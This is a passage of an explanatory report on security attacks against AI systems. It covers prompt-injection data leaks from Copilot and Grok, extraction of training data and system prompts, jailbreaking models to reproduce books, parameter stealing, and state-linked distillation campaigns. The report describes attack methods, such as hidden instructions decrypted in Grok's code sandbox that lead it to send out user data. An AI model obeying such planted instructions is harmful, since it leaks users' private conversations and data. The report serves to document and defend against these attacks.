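Here the employee's browser made the request, so it did cross the firm's network. But a network monitor would have had little reason to flag it, because it went to a Microsoft server that the firm's staff may use all day.

The user only had to ask Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the email. To make retrieval likely, the researchers wrote a long message that repeated the instructions under headings on various office topics. Once Copilot retrieved the email, anything in its context was at risk, including the chat history and any other retrieved files or mail.

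Aim Labs sold protection against such attacks, and Ravia calls EchoLeak the first practical attack on a language model application that adversaries could use. Willison saw it as an extended version of an attack researchers had already carried out on a dozen products. The classifier's failure is probably the more lasting lesson. OpenAI likewise concluded from its own experience that such filters usually miss fully developed attacks, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context.

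Microsoft closed the EchoLeak route, but that did not permanently solve the general problem. In August 2026, SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* mentioned another attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, in which a secret input made it reveal a password. Microsoft has patched that bug too, according to Punto Informatico's *Grok svela dati personali con la generazione dei riassunti*.

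### The Grok leak

The same week, Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) described an attack on xAI's chatbot Grok. The user asks Grok to summarise a web page that contains encrypted text, the key and directions for decrypting it. Input filters don't run code, so they can't decrypt the text and check it for instructions. Grok decrypts it in its own code-running environment. The attacker's instructions then come back as the output of a program that Grok itself ran, and the model treats them as trustworthy. The instructions are to assemble the user's data into what looks like another key, and to open a web address that contains it.

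The data included the current conversation, the user's name and approximate location, and their subscription type. Adversa AI's headline mentions chat histories, but Xakep's *Исследователи обошли защиту Grok и Gemini, отправляя ИИ зашифрованные промпты* (2026) reports that the researchers tested only the current conversation and did not try to reach earlier ones. About 40% of 20 attempts succeeded, but with so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. Most failures occurred because Grok made decryption mistakes, so a more capable model might leak data more often.

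Adversa AI used the same technique to make Google's Gemini produce forbidden content, but could not steal data that way. Gemini's code-running environment has no direct access to outside websites, according to РБК-Украина's *Grok может слить хакерам ваши чаты*, which relays a report by The Register. Both models were susceptible to the technique, but only the one with a way to send data out lost any. This is close to a practical test of Willison's third condition, although the two chatbots also differ in other ways.

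xAI accepted the report in June and did not answer reminders on 4 and 10 August. The attack still worked on 19 August. Grok had leaked before, through images in its iPhone app, as Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* showed in December 2024. xAI closed all the reports in that batch as "Informational".

### What a demonstration proves

All four attacks are demonstrations by researchers. The dates in the table come from the discoverers, with a few additions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* gives the added dates for EchoLeak, the same magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* gives the publication date of ZombieAgent, and Xakep gives the date xAI received its report.

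| | Data at risk | What the user had to do | Reported | Repaired | Made public | Known victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Anything in Copilot's context | Ask a question that brought up the email | January 2025 | May 2025 | 11 June 2025 | None, according to Microsoft |
| ShadowLeak | Connected mailbox, and potentially other connected accounts | Ask for research on their email | 18 June 2025 | Early August 2025 | 18 September 2025 | None reported by Radware |
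| ZombieAgent | Connected accounts, chat history and memory | Ask for a task involving email, or share a file | 26 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 | 8 January 2026 | None reported by Radware |
| Grok leak | Current conversation, name, approximate location, subscription type | Ask for a summary of the attacker's page | 3 June 2026 | Not by late August 2026 | 20 August 2026 | None reported by Adversa AI |

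A demonstration on a live product proves that private data could get out despite the vendor's real defences. It also gives an idea of what an attacker would need. EchoLeak and ShadowLeak required an email account, a server and a lot of patience, all of which a criminal or a state-sponsored group has.

A demonstration doesn't prove that anyone else found the route or used it. Its success rate doesn't carry over to real victims either, because the researchers acted as both attacker and victim. Radware made sure the mailbox contained personal data and chose a request that suited its attack email. A real attacker would have to guess what an employee keeps and what they will ask. All three companies also sell, or sold, protection for AI systems, which gives them a reason to describe their findings in the most alarming way.

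Secondhand accounts sometimes report demonstrations as real attacks. The OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, says that "incidents of data theft had already occurred". The summary is labelled as AI-generated. Radware, which discovered the flaw, describes only its own tests, so anyone using such a database to count attacks would wrongly include this one.

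The lack of known victims is more reassuring for some flaws than for others. For EchoLeak, Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports Microsoft's statement that no attackers had reached user data. Microsoft runs both Copilot and the Teams server that would have relayed the data, so it was well placed to check, though outsiders cannot verify this. A ShadowLeak victim would have seen no sign of the attack on the screen or in the firm's network logs, and so would have had nothing to report. OpenAI writes that most attempts that it knows of to make ChatGPT pass on secrets fail because the model refuses, but it does not separate researchers' attempts from criminals'. The people who discovered the four flaws do not name any real attacker, whether working for a government or not.

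## Extracting training data and hidden instructions from a model

EchoLeak and the other three flaws exposed text from a victim's context or connected accounts. A model can also reveal passages it memorized during training, even when its context contains only a stranger's question.

### Why a model stores passages word for word

During training, the model assigns a probability to each next token in a text, and the developer's software adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token more probable. The loss, which measures the model's error, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the whole text. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) points out that a model that had memorised what follows every opening in its training set would have the lowest loss.

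A large model can memorise passages of its training text even if it barely overfits. Many researchers nevertheless assumed that large models memorised very little, because they associated memorisation with overfitting, which means predicting the training text much better than unfamiliar text. GPT-2, the OpenAI model that Carlini's team studied, barely overfitted, with an average loss only about 10% lower on its training text than on unfamiliar text. But its loss on a few training passages was far lower than on the rest, and it could reproduce many of these exactly.

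One web page in GPT-2's training data repeated some links many times, which let the team test the effect of repetition. They gave three sizes of GPT-2 the start of one of these links and collected 10,000 continuations from each. The largest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, produced every link that occurred 33 times or more. The medium model produced only some of these, and the smallest produced none.

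Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, later found that memorisation grows with the logarithm of model size, of the number of copies in the data, and of the length of the prompt. Going from 10 copies to 100 therefore adds about as much memorisation as going from 100 to 1,000. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) reports similar diminishing returns from repetition. Estimates of the share of training sequences that models memorise range from 0.1% to 10%, according to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), and the memorised passages are spread very unevenly over the data.

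### Extractable, discoverable, or merely present

Suppose one of the engineering firm's salary letters ended up in a model's training data. A stranger might find a prompt that gets the model to print it. Someone who knows how the letter begins might type its first lines and get the rest. Someone who already has a copy might only want to know whether the model was trained on it.

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) formally defines the first two cases. Here, X is the training set and Gen(p) is the text a model produces from a prompt p.

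- Extractable memorisation: a string x in X meets this condition if an attacker without access to X can construct a prompt p such that Gen(p) = x.
- Discoverable memorisation: if X contains p immediately followed by x, then x meets this condition when Gen(p) = x. The tester has to supply the true beginning.
- Membership inference, the third case, is an attack that takes a model and a string x and decides whether x ∈ X. A looser version asks whether X contains any string of the same length within a chosen distance of x.

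Taken literally, the first definition can be met by telling a chatbot to repeat a sentence, which it will do whether or not the sentence was in its training data. A model can also produce a common phrase because it is predictable. Researchers therefore usually require an exact match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Nasr's team chose this length after checking news articles written later than the training datasets. Apart from quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that length to set the threshold.

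The probability that a model will produce a passage is the product of the probabilities it gives each token. If it gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 0.5, it will produce the passage about once in 10^15 tries. At 0.99 per token, the chance is about 60%. A model is therefore very unlikely to reproduce a long passage exactly unless it has learned it.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, propose replacing the fixed length with a comparison against text the model was not trained on. They gave a model the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 similar passages from entries dated after its training ended. With 10-token endings, it completed 7.54% of the first group and 1.84% of the second, which it could not have memorised. About a quarter of the apparent extractions could therefore be false. With 50-token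 endings, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%.

Under their revised definition, a string is extractably memorised only if the model gives it a higher probability than comparable unseen text could explain and an attacker could almost certainly obtain it within a realistic number of queries. The open model Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* by the first condition alone, but only 12.3% of the book was extractable word for word within 100,000 queries.

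Membership inference reveals less and doesn't work very well on large models. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) tested one of the strongest known attacks, which requires training many additional models for comparison. The score was the chance that the attack rated a random training text as more likely to be training data than a random text from outside the training set, so guessing would give 0.5. In practical settings, the score stayed below 0.7 on models with at most a billion parameters.

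### GPT-2 and ChatGPT

Carlini's team chose GPT-2 because its training data came from the public web, so extracting it would do little harm. They generated 600,000 samples and looked for those that the model could predict unusually easily. This alone mostly turned up repetitive text. Comparing the model with an ordinary compression program worked better, because if the model easily predicts a string of random characters that the program can't shorten, the model has probably memorised it.

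The team picked 1,800 candidates and searched for them online, and OpenAI checked them against the training data. They confirmed 604 distinct memorised samples. Of these, 46 contained the names of people outside the news, and 32 contained contact details, half of them for private individuals. Some memorised strings came from a single web page, and some of the memorised text had since disappeared from the web.

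ChatGPT's chat training made memorised text harder to extract but did not remove it. When Nasr's team prompted ChatGPT with random snippets from Wikipedia in 2023, only 0.02% of its output tokens were in 50-token passages copied from known web text, compared with 0.85% for a similar OpenAI model without the chat training. But when the team asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever, it did so several hundred times and then produced unrelated text, some of it copied from its training data.

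Nasr and colleagues could not search OpenAI's training set, so they compared the model's output with nine terabytes of public web text. With $200 worth of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages. They also checked 15,000 outputs for personal data and found memorised examples in 16.9% of them, which identified dozens of people.

The peer-reviewed version, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), reports 27,171 passages for the same $200, or less than a cent each. Extracting 23 passages from Gemini 1.5 Pro cost $113, or about $5 each. OpenAI had blocked the repeated-word attack by then, but the researchers had also found a method that used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which trains a model further on a customer's examples. They trained ChatGPT to continue text rather than converse, and it reproduced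 training data in more than 23% of attempts. They could also target particular news articles and books. They thought this weakness would be harder to fix without large changes to the fine-tuning service.

### Whole books from commercial models

By 2025, researchers could recover much longer texts. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried thirteen books on four commercial models in August and September 2025. They supplied a sentence or so from the start of a book, asked for an exact continuation, and then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied at once. The other two models refused, so the researchers jailbroke them by sending random variations of the request until one worked. The results for the first *Harry Potter* novel were:

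| | Share of the book recovered | Variations tried | Longest near-exact passage | Cost of the continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | None needed | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | None needed | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 | 821 words | $1.37 |

The scoring counted only matching passages of at least 100 words and allowed just small gaps within each. As a check, the team tried to extract a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and failed.

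These figures can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each and mostly reported the best run. They chose mainly books that Llama was known to have memorised, but most attempts still recovered 10% or less. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but it may have memorised more. The researchers told the companies about the method in September 2025, and it still worked on some of the systems in December. It may or may not work on the models that have replaced them.

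*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) reports that three leading models, after being fine-tuned to expand plot summaries into prose, reproduced up to 85–90% of books left out of the fine-tuning. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, rejects this figure because it counts any run of five matching words, pooled over 100 attempts at every excerpt. The summaries may also have given away some of the wording, and there was no control using books the models had never seen. Cooper co-wrote several of the studies that set the 50-token standard, so he is defending his own methods, but his objection looks right because many ten-token matches turned out to be explicable without memorisation. He accepts the longest passages, some of them hundreds of words long, as genuine extraction.

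### Recovering the system prompt

A model can reveal its system prompt without having memorised it, because the prompt is in its context. Extracting text is easier than telling whether that text is the real prompt or an invented one.

Researchers can avoid the problem by writing the system prompt themselves and comparing it with what the attack recovers. *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2025) counts an extraction as successful when the similarity score between the two texts passes a set threshold, and records exact matches separately. Attackers targeting a commercial product don't have the original, and few will get the kind of confirmation that Microsoft gave for Bing Chat's prompt. *Just Ask* (2026) describes a programming agent that extracts the prompt several times and checks whether the versions agree. In controlled tests with known prompts, agreement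 between versions correlated with similarity to the original at 0.94. This is good evidence that the check works, but a model could still give the same false answer every time.

The 2025 study tested its attacks on five models. Without a defence, they succeeded between 45.5% and 93% of the time on its synthetic system prompts. Adding an instruction not to reveal the prompt cut this to zero for two models, but another still revealed its prompt 74.5% of the time. Filtering the output for the prompt's text held the rate to 4% or less. *Just Ask*, whose agent looks for new approaches when one fails, reports that simple instructions not to reveal the prompt gave minimal protection and that no defence stopped determined attempts entirely. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) finds that a filter that scores each incoming question for risk catches crude requests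 but does less well against an attacker who adapts over several turns.

Security specialists tell operators never to put passwords or access keys in a system prompt, because the model must be able to read the prompt to follow it and may repeat anything it can read. A key belongs in the software that carries out tool calls, where the model can trigger its use without seeing it. Access rules belong there too. If only the system prompt prevents a customer from seeing another customer's orders, an attacker who reads it learns which rule to get around. Even a prompt without secrets can show when the model will refuse, which helps an attacker write a jailbreak for it.

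### What an intelligence service could gain

Popular novels are close to ideal for extraction because the web contains many copies and anyone can look up the first sentence. An intelligence service usually wants a document that few people have seen. Such a document will seldom have been repeated in a public model's training data, and the service may not know how it begins. The service could query the model at random instead, but then it cannot choose which text it gets. Over 93% of the passages extracted from ChatGPT appeared only once in its output.

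A state-sponsored actor would also struggle to tell real secrets from invented ones. Nasr's team confirmed its passages by finding them in public web text, so it could confirm only text that was already public. A spy who extracted a confidential letter would have no second copy to compare it with. Deleted web pages are a more plausible target, since a model may preserve text that its owner has taken down, but web archives often provide the same text with less effort.

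A model fine-tuned on confidential records is a much better target. If the engineering firm trained one on its quotations and personnel letters, any passage it memorised could be valuable. Many letters would also share a standard opening, so an outsider who had received one could prompt the model with the real opening of others. Carlini's team raised this concern in 2020, citing Gmail's autocomplete, which Google had trained on users' private messages.

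As a baseline for its own method, *Memory Decoder at Scale* (2026) tested a small model trained further on biological data. Given the start of an answer from that data, the model reproduced the next 16 tokens exactly in 42.4% of cases. This is weak evidence of memorisation, because the strings were short and the researchers did not test the model on unseen text for comparison. A firm can lower the risk of extraction by removing names and duplicate passages before training. It can also use differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any single record can affect the model, but this usually makes the model less accurate and training slower.

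The attacker still needs access to the model. An outsider cannot query a fine-tuned model that is restricted to employees unless the firm leaves its server open or the outsider steals a login. If the firm offers the model to customers, the attacker can get access by subscribing.

Researchers carried out all the extractions described here, and none of their studies identifies a state-linked group that has recovered training data or a system prompt. The researchers were not looking for one, so the lack of examples is little evidence either way. Such an attack consists of questions put to a model, and whoever hosts the model has the records of those questions.

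## Copying a model's abilities by querying it at scale

Some companies that host commercial models have published findings from those records. The outsiders they describe wanted many good answers to train their own model on, rather than a stored document or a system prompt. Google and Anthropic each described such campaigns in February 2026. The US agencies' advisory on six Chinese companies followed in September.

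### Training a student on a teacher's answers

In distillation, a student model learns from the answers of a teacher model. The student has usually already learned from trillions of tokens of general text, and its developer uses the teacher's answers to improve it at particular tasks.

1. The developer writes or generates prompts that exercise the ability it wants. An example in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. One such prompt looks like ordinary work, but Anthropic saw variations arrive tens of thousands of times.
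2. The developer sends the prompts to the teacher, stores the answers and throws out the poor ones, such as programs that don't run.
3. The developer fine-tunes the student on the remaining pairs of prompt and answer.

The last step uses the same kind of loss as ordinary training. Write x for a prompt, y₁, …, y_T for the tokens of the teacher's answer, and θ for the student's parameters. The developer's software adjusts θ to minimise

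L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}),

where p_θ is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token, and the sum runs over every token of every answer. If the student gives the teacher's token a probability of 0.1, that token adds about 2.3 to the loss. At 0.9 it adds about 0.1. Training therefore pushes the student towards writing what the teacher would have written.

A developer can distil its own model more efficiently than an outsider can, because it can see the probability the teacher model gave to every possible next token, not only the token it produced. The student model can then learn, for instance, that the teacher gave two words almost the same probability. An outsider usually gets only plain text, and needs more of it to make up for the missing detail.

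In a form of reinforcement learning, the teacher scores answers that the student writes, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The student can develop approaches that the teacher never wrote down, and the teacher may only have to return a number. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the R1 model, had Claude grade answers against a rubric.

### Why the working is worth more than the answer

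Suppose an employee of the engineering firm asks whether a valve rated for 16 bar is safe on a pipe that runs at 12 bar and may surge to 1.4 times that pressure. The correct answer is no, which a student trained only on that word could have guessed. A worked answer shows that the surge reaches 12 × 1.4 = 16.8 bar, which exceeds the valve's rating, and the student can use the same method for other valves. The worked answer also contributes dozens of terms to the loss, compared with one or two for the bare answer, and most of them are for steps that carry over to other problems.

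Many current models write out steps like these before they answer. Developers call the written steps a reasoning trace or chain of thought, and they have a commercial reason to hide them. Google, for example, usually shows users only a summary of Gemini's trace. A summary lets a user follow the general approach but omits many of the steps that a student model would learn from.

In the February 2026 edition of its tracker, Google Threat Intelligence Group described an attempt to get Gemini's full reasoning traces with more than 100,000 prompts. The prompts told Gemini to write its thinking in the same language as the user's question. The questions covered a wide variety of tasks, so Google concluded that the senders wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google reports that its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the traces.

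A competitor can also get useful reasoning steps without seeing the hidden trace. Anthropic found that DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Claude composes this explanation afterwards, so it may not match the steps that led to the answer. The student's developer can still use it, because the steps only have to reach the right result. Hiding the trace therefore protects less than it seems to, since competitors can request explanations just as customers do.

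### Recovering the parameters themselves

A distilled student behaves somewhat like its teacher but has different parameters. Other research tries to calculate the teacher's own parameters from its output. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) did this for the last layer of two OpenAI models.

At its final step, a language model holds a list of d numbers, the hidden vector h, and turns it into a score for every token in its vocabulary. It does so by multiplying h by a fixed matrix W, which has one row for each token and d columns:

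z = W·h.

The model then converts the scores z into probabilities. GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, while d is typically a few thousand, so the list of scores contains far less independent information than its length suggests.

In a toy model with five tokens and d = 2, every list of five scores is a mixture of the same two columns of W. Two different prompts will normally give two independent lists, but any further list must be a combination of those two, so an outsider who keeps querying the model can learn that d = 2. When Carlini and colleagues tried this on Pythia-1.4B, an open model with d = 2,048, the number of independent lists rose with the number of queries until it reached 2,048 and then stopped. Computers round their results, so the researchers looked for a sharp drop in how much each further direction contributed rather than an exact zero.

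The outsider can also use the collected lists to find W·G, where G is some unknown invertible d × d matrix. The lists don't determine G because (W·G)·(G⁻¹·h) = W·h, so a model with the matrix W·G and hidden vectors G⁻¹·h gives exactly the same scores.

No commercial API that the researchers knew of returned complete lists of scores. OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers could therefore assemble the whole list a few entries at a time by raising different tokens into the top five. For OpenAI's small model ada, they found d = 1,024 for about $1 and the matrix for about $4. For babbage, with d = 2,048, the costs were $2 and $12. Finding the dimension of one version of GPT-3.5 cost $200. OpenAI confirmed that the dimension was correct, and the researchers withheld it at the company's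 request. They estimated that extracting that model's matrix would cost another $2,000, but they did not extract it.

The attack recovers very little of a large model. LLaMA 65B, one of the open models in the tests, has a vocabulary of 32,000 and a hidden dimension of 8,192, so its final matrix holds about 262 million numbers, or 0.4% of its 65 billion parameters. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the next layer, because the operations there are not simple multiplications. OpenAI and Google have since changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The researchers had suggested, among other remedies, preventing customers from adjusting scores and reading log-probabilities in the same request, which would make the attack ten times as expensive.

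The researchers did not settle whether such attacks threaten developers more than distillation does. The campaigns that Google, Anthropic and the US agencies have described since then all aimed to collect answers for training a model. Distillation makes sense for a rival company, which wants a model that can write software and has little use for an exact copy of 0.4% of another company's model.

### The companies' accounts

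Google Threat Intelligence Group attributed the extraction attempts against Gemini to researchers and private companies around the world. It didn't say who had sent the 100,000 prompts. It also reported that during 2025 it saw no direct attack on a leading model by any of the state hacking or influence groups it tracks. This is one of the few explicit negative findings on state-sponsored groups, and it comes from a company that can read its own model's logs. But it covers only groups Google already tracks and activity Google could connect to them.

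Eleven days later, on 23 February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies by name. It counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| | Exchanges | What the prompts sought | What tied the accounts to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
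| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning with tools, coding, computer use and vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents and the use of tools | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a paying customer who uses the model heavily could also reach. The evidence of copying therefore comes from the pattern across accounts. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, shared payment methods and sent their traffic in coordinated bursts. MiniMax made about four-fifths of the exchanges in the three campaigns, while DeepSeek, by far the best known of the three companies, made less than 1%.

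Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Ordinary use by unconnected customers is unlikely to explain such a quick shift.

Anthropic says it has high confidence in all three attributions, some of which rest on other companies' sightings of the same actors, but it has published none of the metadata. It also describes a proxy network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with other customers' requests, but Anthropic doesn't explain how it separated the two in its counts. Anthropic competes with these companies, and it used the same post to argue for export controls on advanced chips.

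OpenAI made a similar accusation that month. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect model outputs automatically and had used third-party routers to get round OpenAI's access restrictions. Two rival companies with separate logs describe much the same behaviour by DeepSeek, which is stronger evidence than either account alone.

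Anthropic made its largest accusation in a letter of 10 June to two US senators. According to a news report carried by Euronext, operators affiliated with the Chinese technology group Alibaba and its AI laboratory, Qwen, held more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 per account. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* adds that the operators wanted to copy Claude's skill at software engineering and agentic reasoning. "Affiliated" could mean a contractor or a subsidiary. Alibaba did not immediately reply to the reporters.

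By then the White House had addressed the matter in NSTM-4, a memorandum of 23 April from its science adviser, Michael Kratsios. He wrote that the government had information about deliberate, industrial-scale distillation campaigns by foreign entities, mainly in China, according to PC Gamer. The Chinese embassy called this "pure slander". Kratsios promised to share information with American developers, help them coordinate and look for ways to hold the foreign companies accountable, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The memorandum set out policy, and the government did not make a detailed public accusation until September.

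### The September advisory, company by company

On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development. The table lists the agencies' main allegations. The entry for Z.AI also draws on Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

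| | When | American models (selection) | Abilities sought | Model trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude 3.7 to Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5; GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5; Gemini 2.5 previews; Grok 4 | Legal work, writing with reasoned drafts, agent functions | R1, V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Fable 5; GPT-4o and several versions of GPT-5; Gemini 2.5; Grok Code Fast-1 | Software engineering, mathematics, reinforcement learning | Kimi K2, Kimi K3 |
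| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude 4, Claude Opus and Sonnet, GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer service, images and characters | Qwen family |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus; Gemini 1, 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro | Reasoning, software engineering | M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5; GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 versions | Coding, agent functions | Step 4 |
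| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Reasoning | Not named |

Some details in the agencies' account are inconsistent. The agencies write that DeepSeek used all the models on its list to train R1 and V3, and that R1 came out in early 2025. But the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, after the period that the agencies give for the campaign. DeepSeek cannot have used GPT-5 to train the original R1, but it issued later versions of both models, and the agencies may mean those. Moonshot's list oddly includes GPT-oss-20b, which nobody needs a false account to use because OpenAI published it for anyone to download and run.

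These slips suggest that the lists include every American model a company's staff used, without much effort to establish which of them contributed to which product. MiniMax's entry suggests the same, because the agencies mention that the company used Claude Code for its own software development, which may break Anthropic's rules but isn't in itself distillation. The slips don't show that the campaigns never happened.

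MiniMax's entry also contains the advisory's only explicit reference to prompt injection. The agencies allege that the company used injections to try to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product. They don't give the wording or the purpose, or say whether the attempts worked. One plausible purpose is to keep Claude's name out of the training data, because a student model trained on answers that mention Claude may introduce itself as Claude. If the injected text overrode Anthropic's instructions to the agent about its identity, this was direct prompt injection, with MiniMax as the user and Anthropic as the operator. It would then be a rare official allegation of prompt injection against a named company.

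### Transfer stations

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so a developer in Shanghai who wants Claude's answers to a million programming tasks needs an intermediary. U.S. agencies describe a grey market of proxy services, known as transfer stations, that resell access to American models. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), these services charge a fraction of the official price and bypass both Chinese and American access controls.

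The developer sends each request to the station as if it were the model's own API. Software removes details that could identify the sender, picks an account from a large pool and passes the request on. The request may go to the company that made the model, a cloud company that also hosts it, or an aggregator that sells access to many models. The answer comes back the same way. If a whole route closes, traffic switches automatically to another, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

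The low prices come partly from subscriptions. A premium subscription costs a fixed sum a month, set on the expectation that one person will use it only part of the time. Running a pool of subscriptions around the clock therefore yields far more tokens for the money than paying by the token. According to SecureWorld, StepFun organised its access around pools of employees' accounts and spread sessions evenly across them. The companies also tested the quality of the answers they received, in case a provider had started to send them worse ones, as the agencies recommend providers do to suspected distillers.

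This market makes attribution harder. The provider sees a station's accounts, and the station may serve students, software firms and AI laboratories at the same time. To connect a request to a particular company, an investigator needs identifying information that is still attached after the request passes through the station. In Anthropic's February cases, that was largely metadata. If the stations now remove metadata automatically, later accusations will probably have to rely on weaker evidence such as timing and subject matter. A state-sponsored hacking group could buy from the same stations and have its requests mixed in with everyone else's, but neither the companies nor the agencies have described a group that did so.

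### Who knew in Beijing

The advisory's phrase "likely with Chinese government awareness" does not go as far as alleging that the government directed the activity. SecureWorld points out that the agencies present no direct evidence of state direction and that even government awareness is presented as an inference.

The claim that Chinese officials were aware is significant only if it refers to the last months of 2024, or if they knew details that no newspaper had printed. When R1 came out in January 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said publicly that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, so Chinese officials who followed the news knew of the allegation from then on. The agencies don't specify which part of the government knew, or since when.

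Just Security makes a different case for a connection to the state. It cites dozens of contracts in which the Chinese military bought systems built on DeepSeek's models, and a statement by US officials that DeepSeek has willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations. If this is right, abilities taken from American models may well end up in state hands. That gives Washington good reason to care about distillation, but the purchases do not show that the Chinese government ordered any distillation.

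One reported event is more consistent with the Chinese government knowing about the campaigns than with it directing them. The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms fall on report of DeepSeek, Moonshot probe* cites a report by The Information that Chinese regulators opened a data security investigation of the two companies in September. Anthropic had earlier accused them of routing sensitive data through Claude. A government that had directed the campaigns would have less reason to investigate the companies for using Claude. But one part of a government can investigate what another part encouraged, and the regulators were reportedly concerned about data leaving China, not the copying.

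China's official replies mix denial with justification. Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the embassy in Washington, called the advisory a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry", according to Shepard (2026), *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes a Commerce Ministry statement that called the claims groundless and without legal basis. The same statement described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. Offering this second argument would make little sense unless some distillation had taken place. The ministry also threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, according to an Associated Press report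 carried by Broadband Breakfast, *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). None of the six companies answered reporters' requests for comment on the advisory.

An outsider can check very little of this. The agencies don't publish the underlying logs, and they report billions of tokens for the group as a whole, whereas Anthropic gave a count for each company. The advisory also isn't fully independent of the companies' own accounts. Anthropic's February post includes both the claim that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours and the description of DeepSeek's prompts for imagined reasoning. The post and the advisory may rely on the same logs for these points, in which case they aren't separate confirmations. The agencies presumably have their own intelligence too, but they haven't shown which findings come from it.

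### Breach of contract, fraud or theft

Google, which sells a distillation service to its cloud customers, describes unauthorised distillation as a breach of its terms of service and in effect a form of intellectual property theft. The breach is much easier to establish than the theft, because a thief normally deprives the owner of something or takes a secret, whereas a distiller receives answers that the provider chose to supply, usually for money. Fortune (2026) described the February accusations as part of a dispute over where wrongdoing ends and standard industry practice begins.

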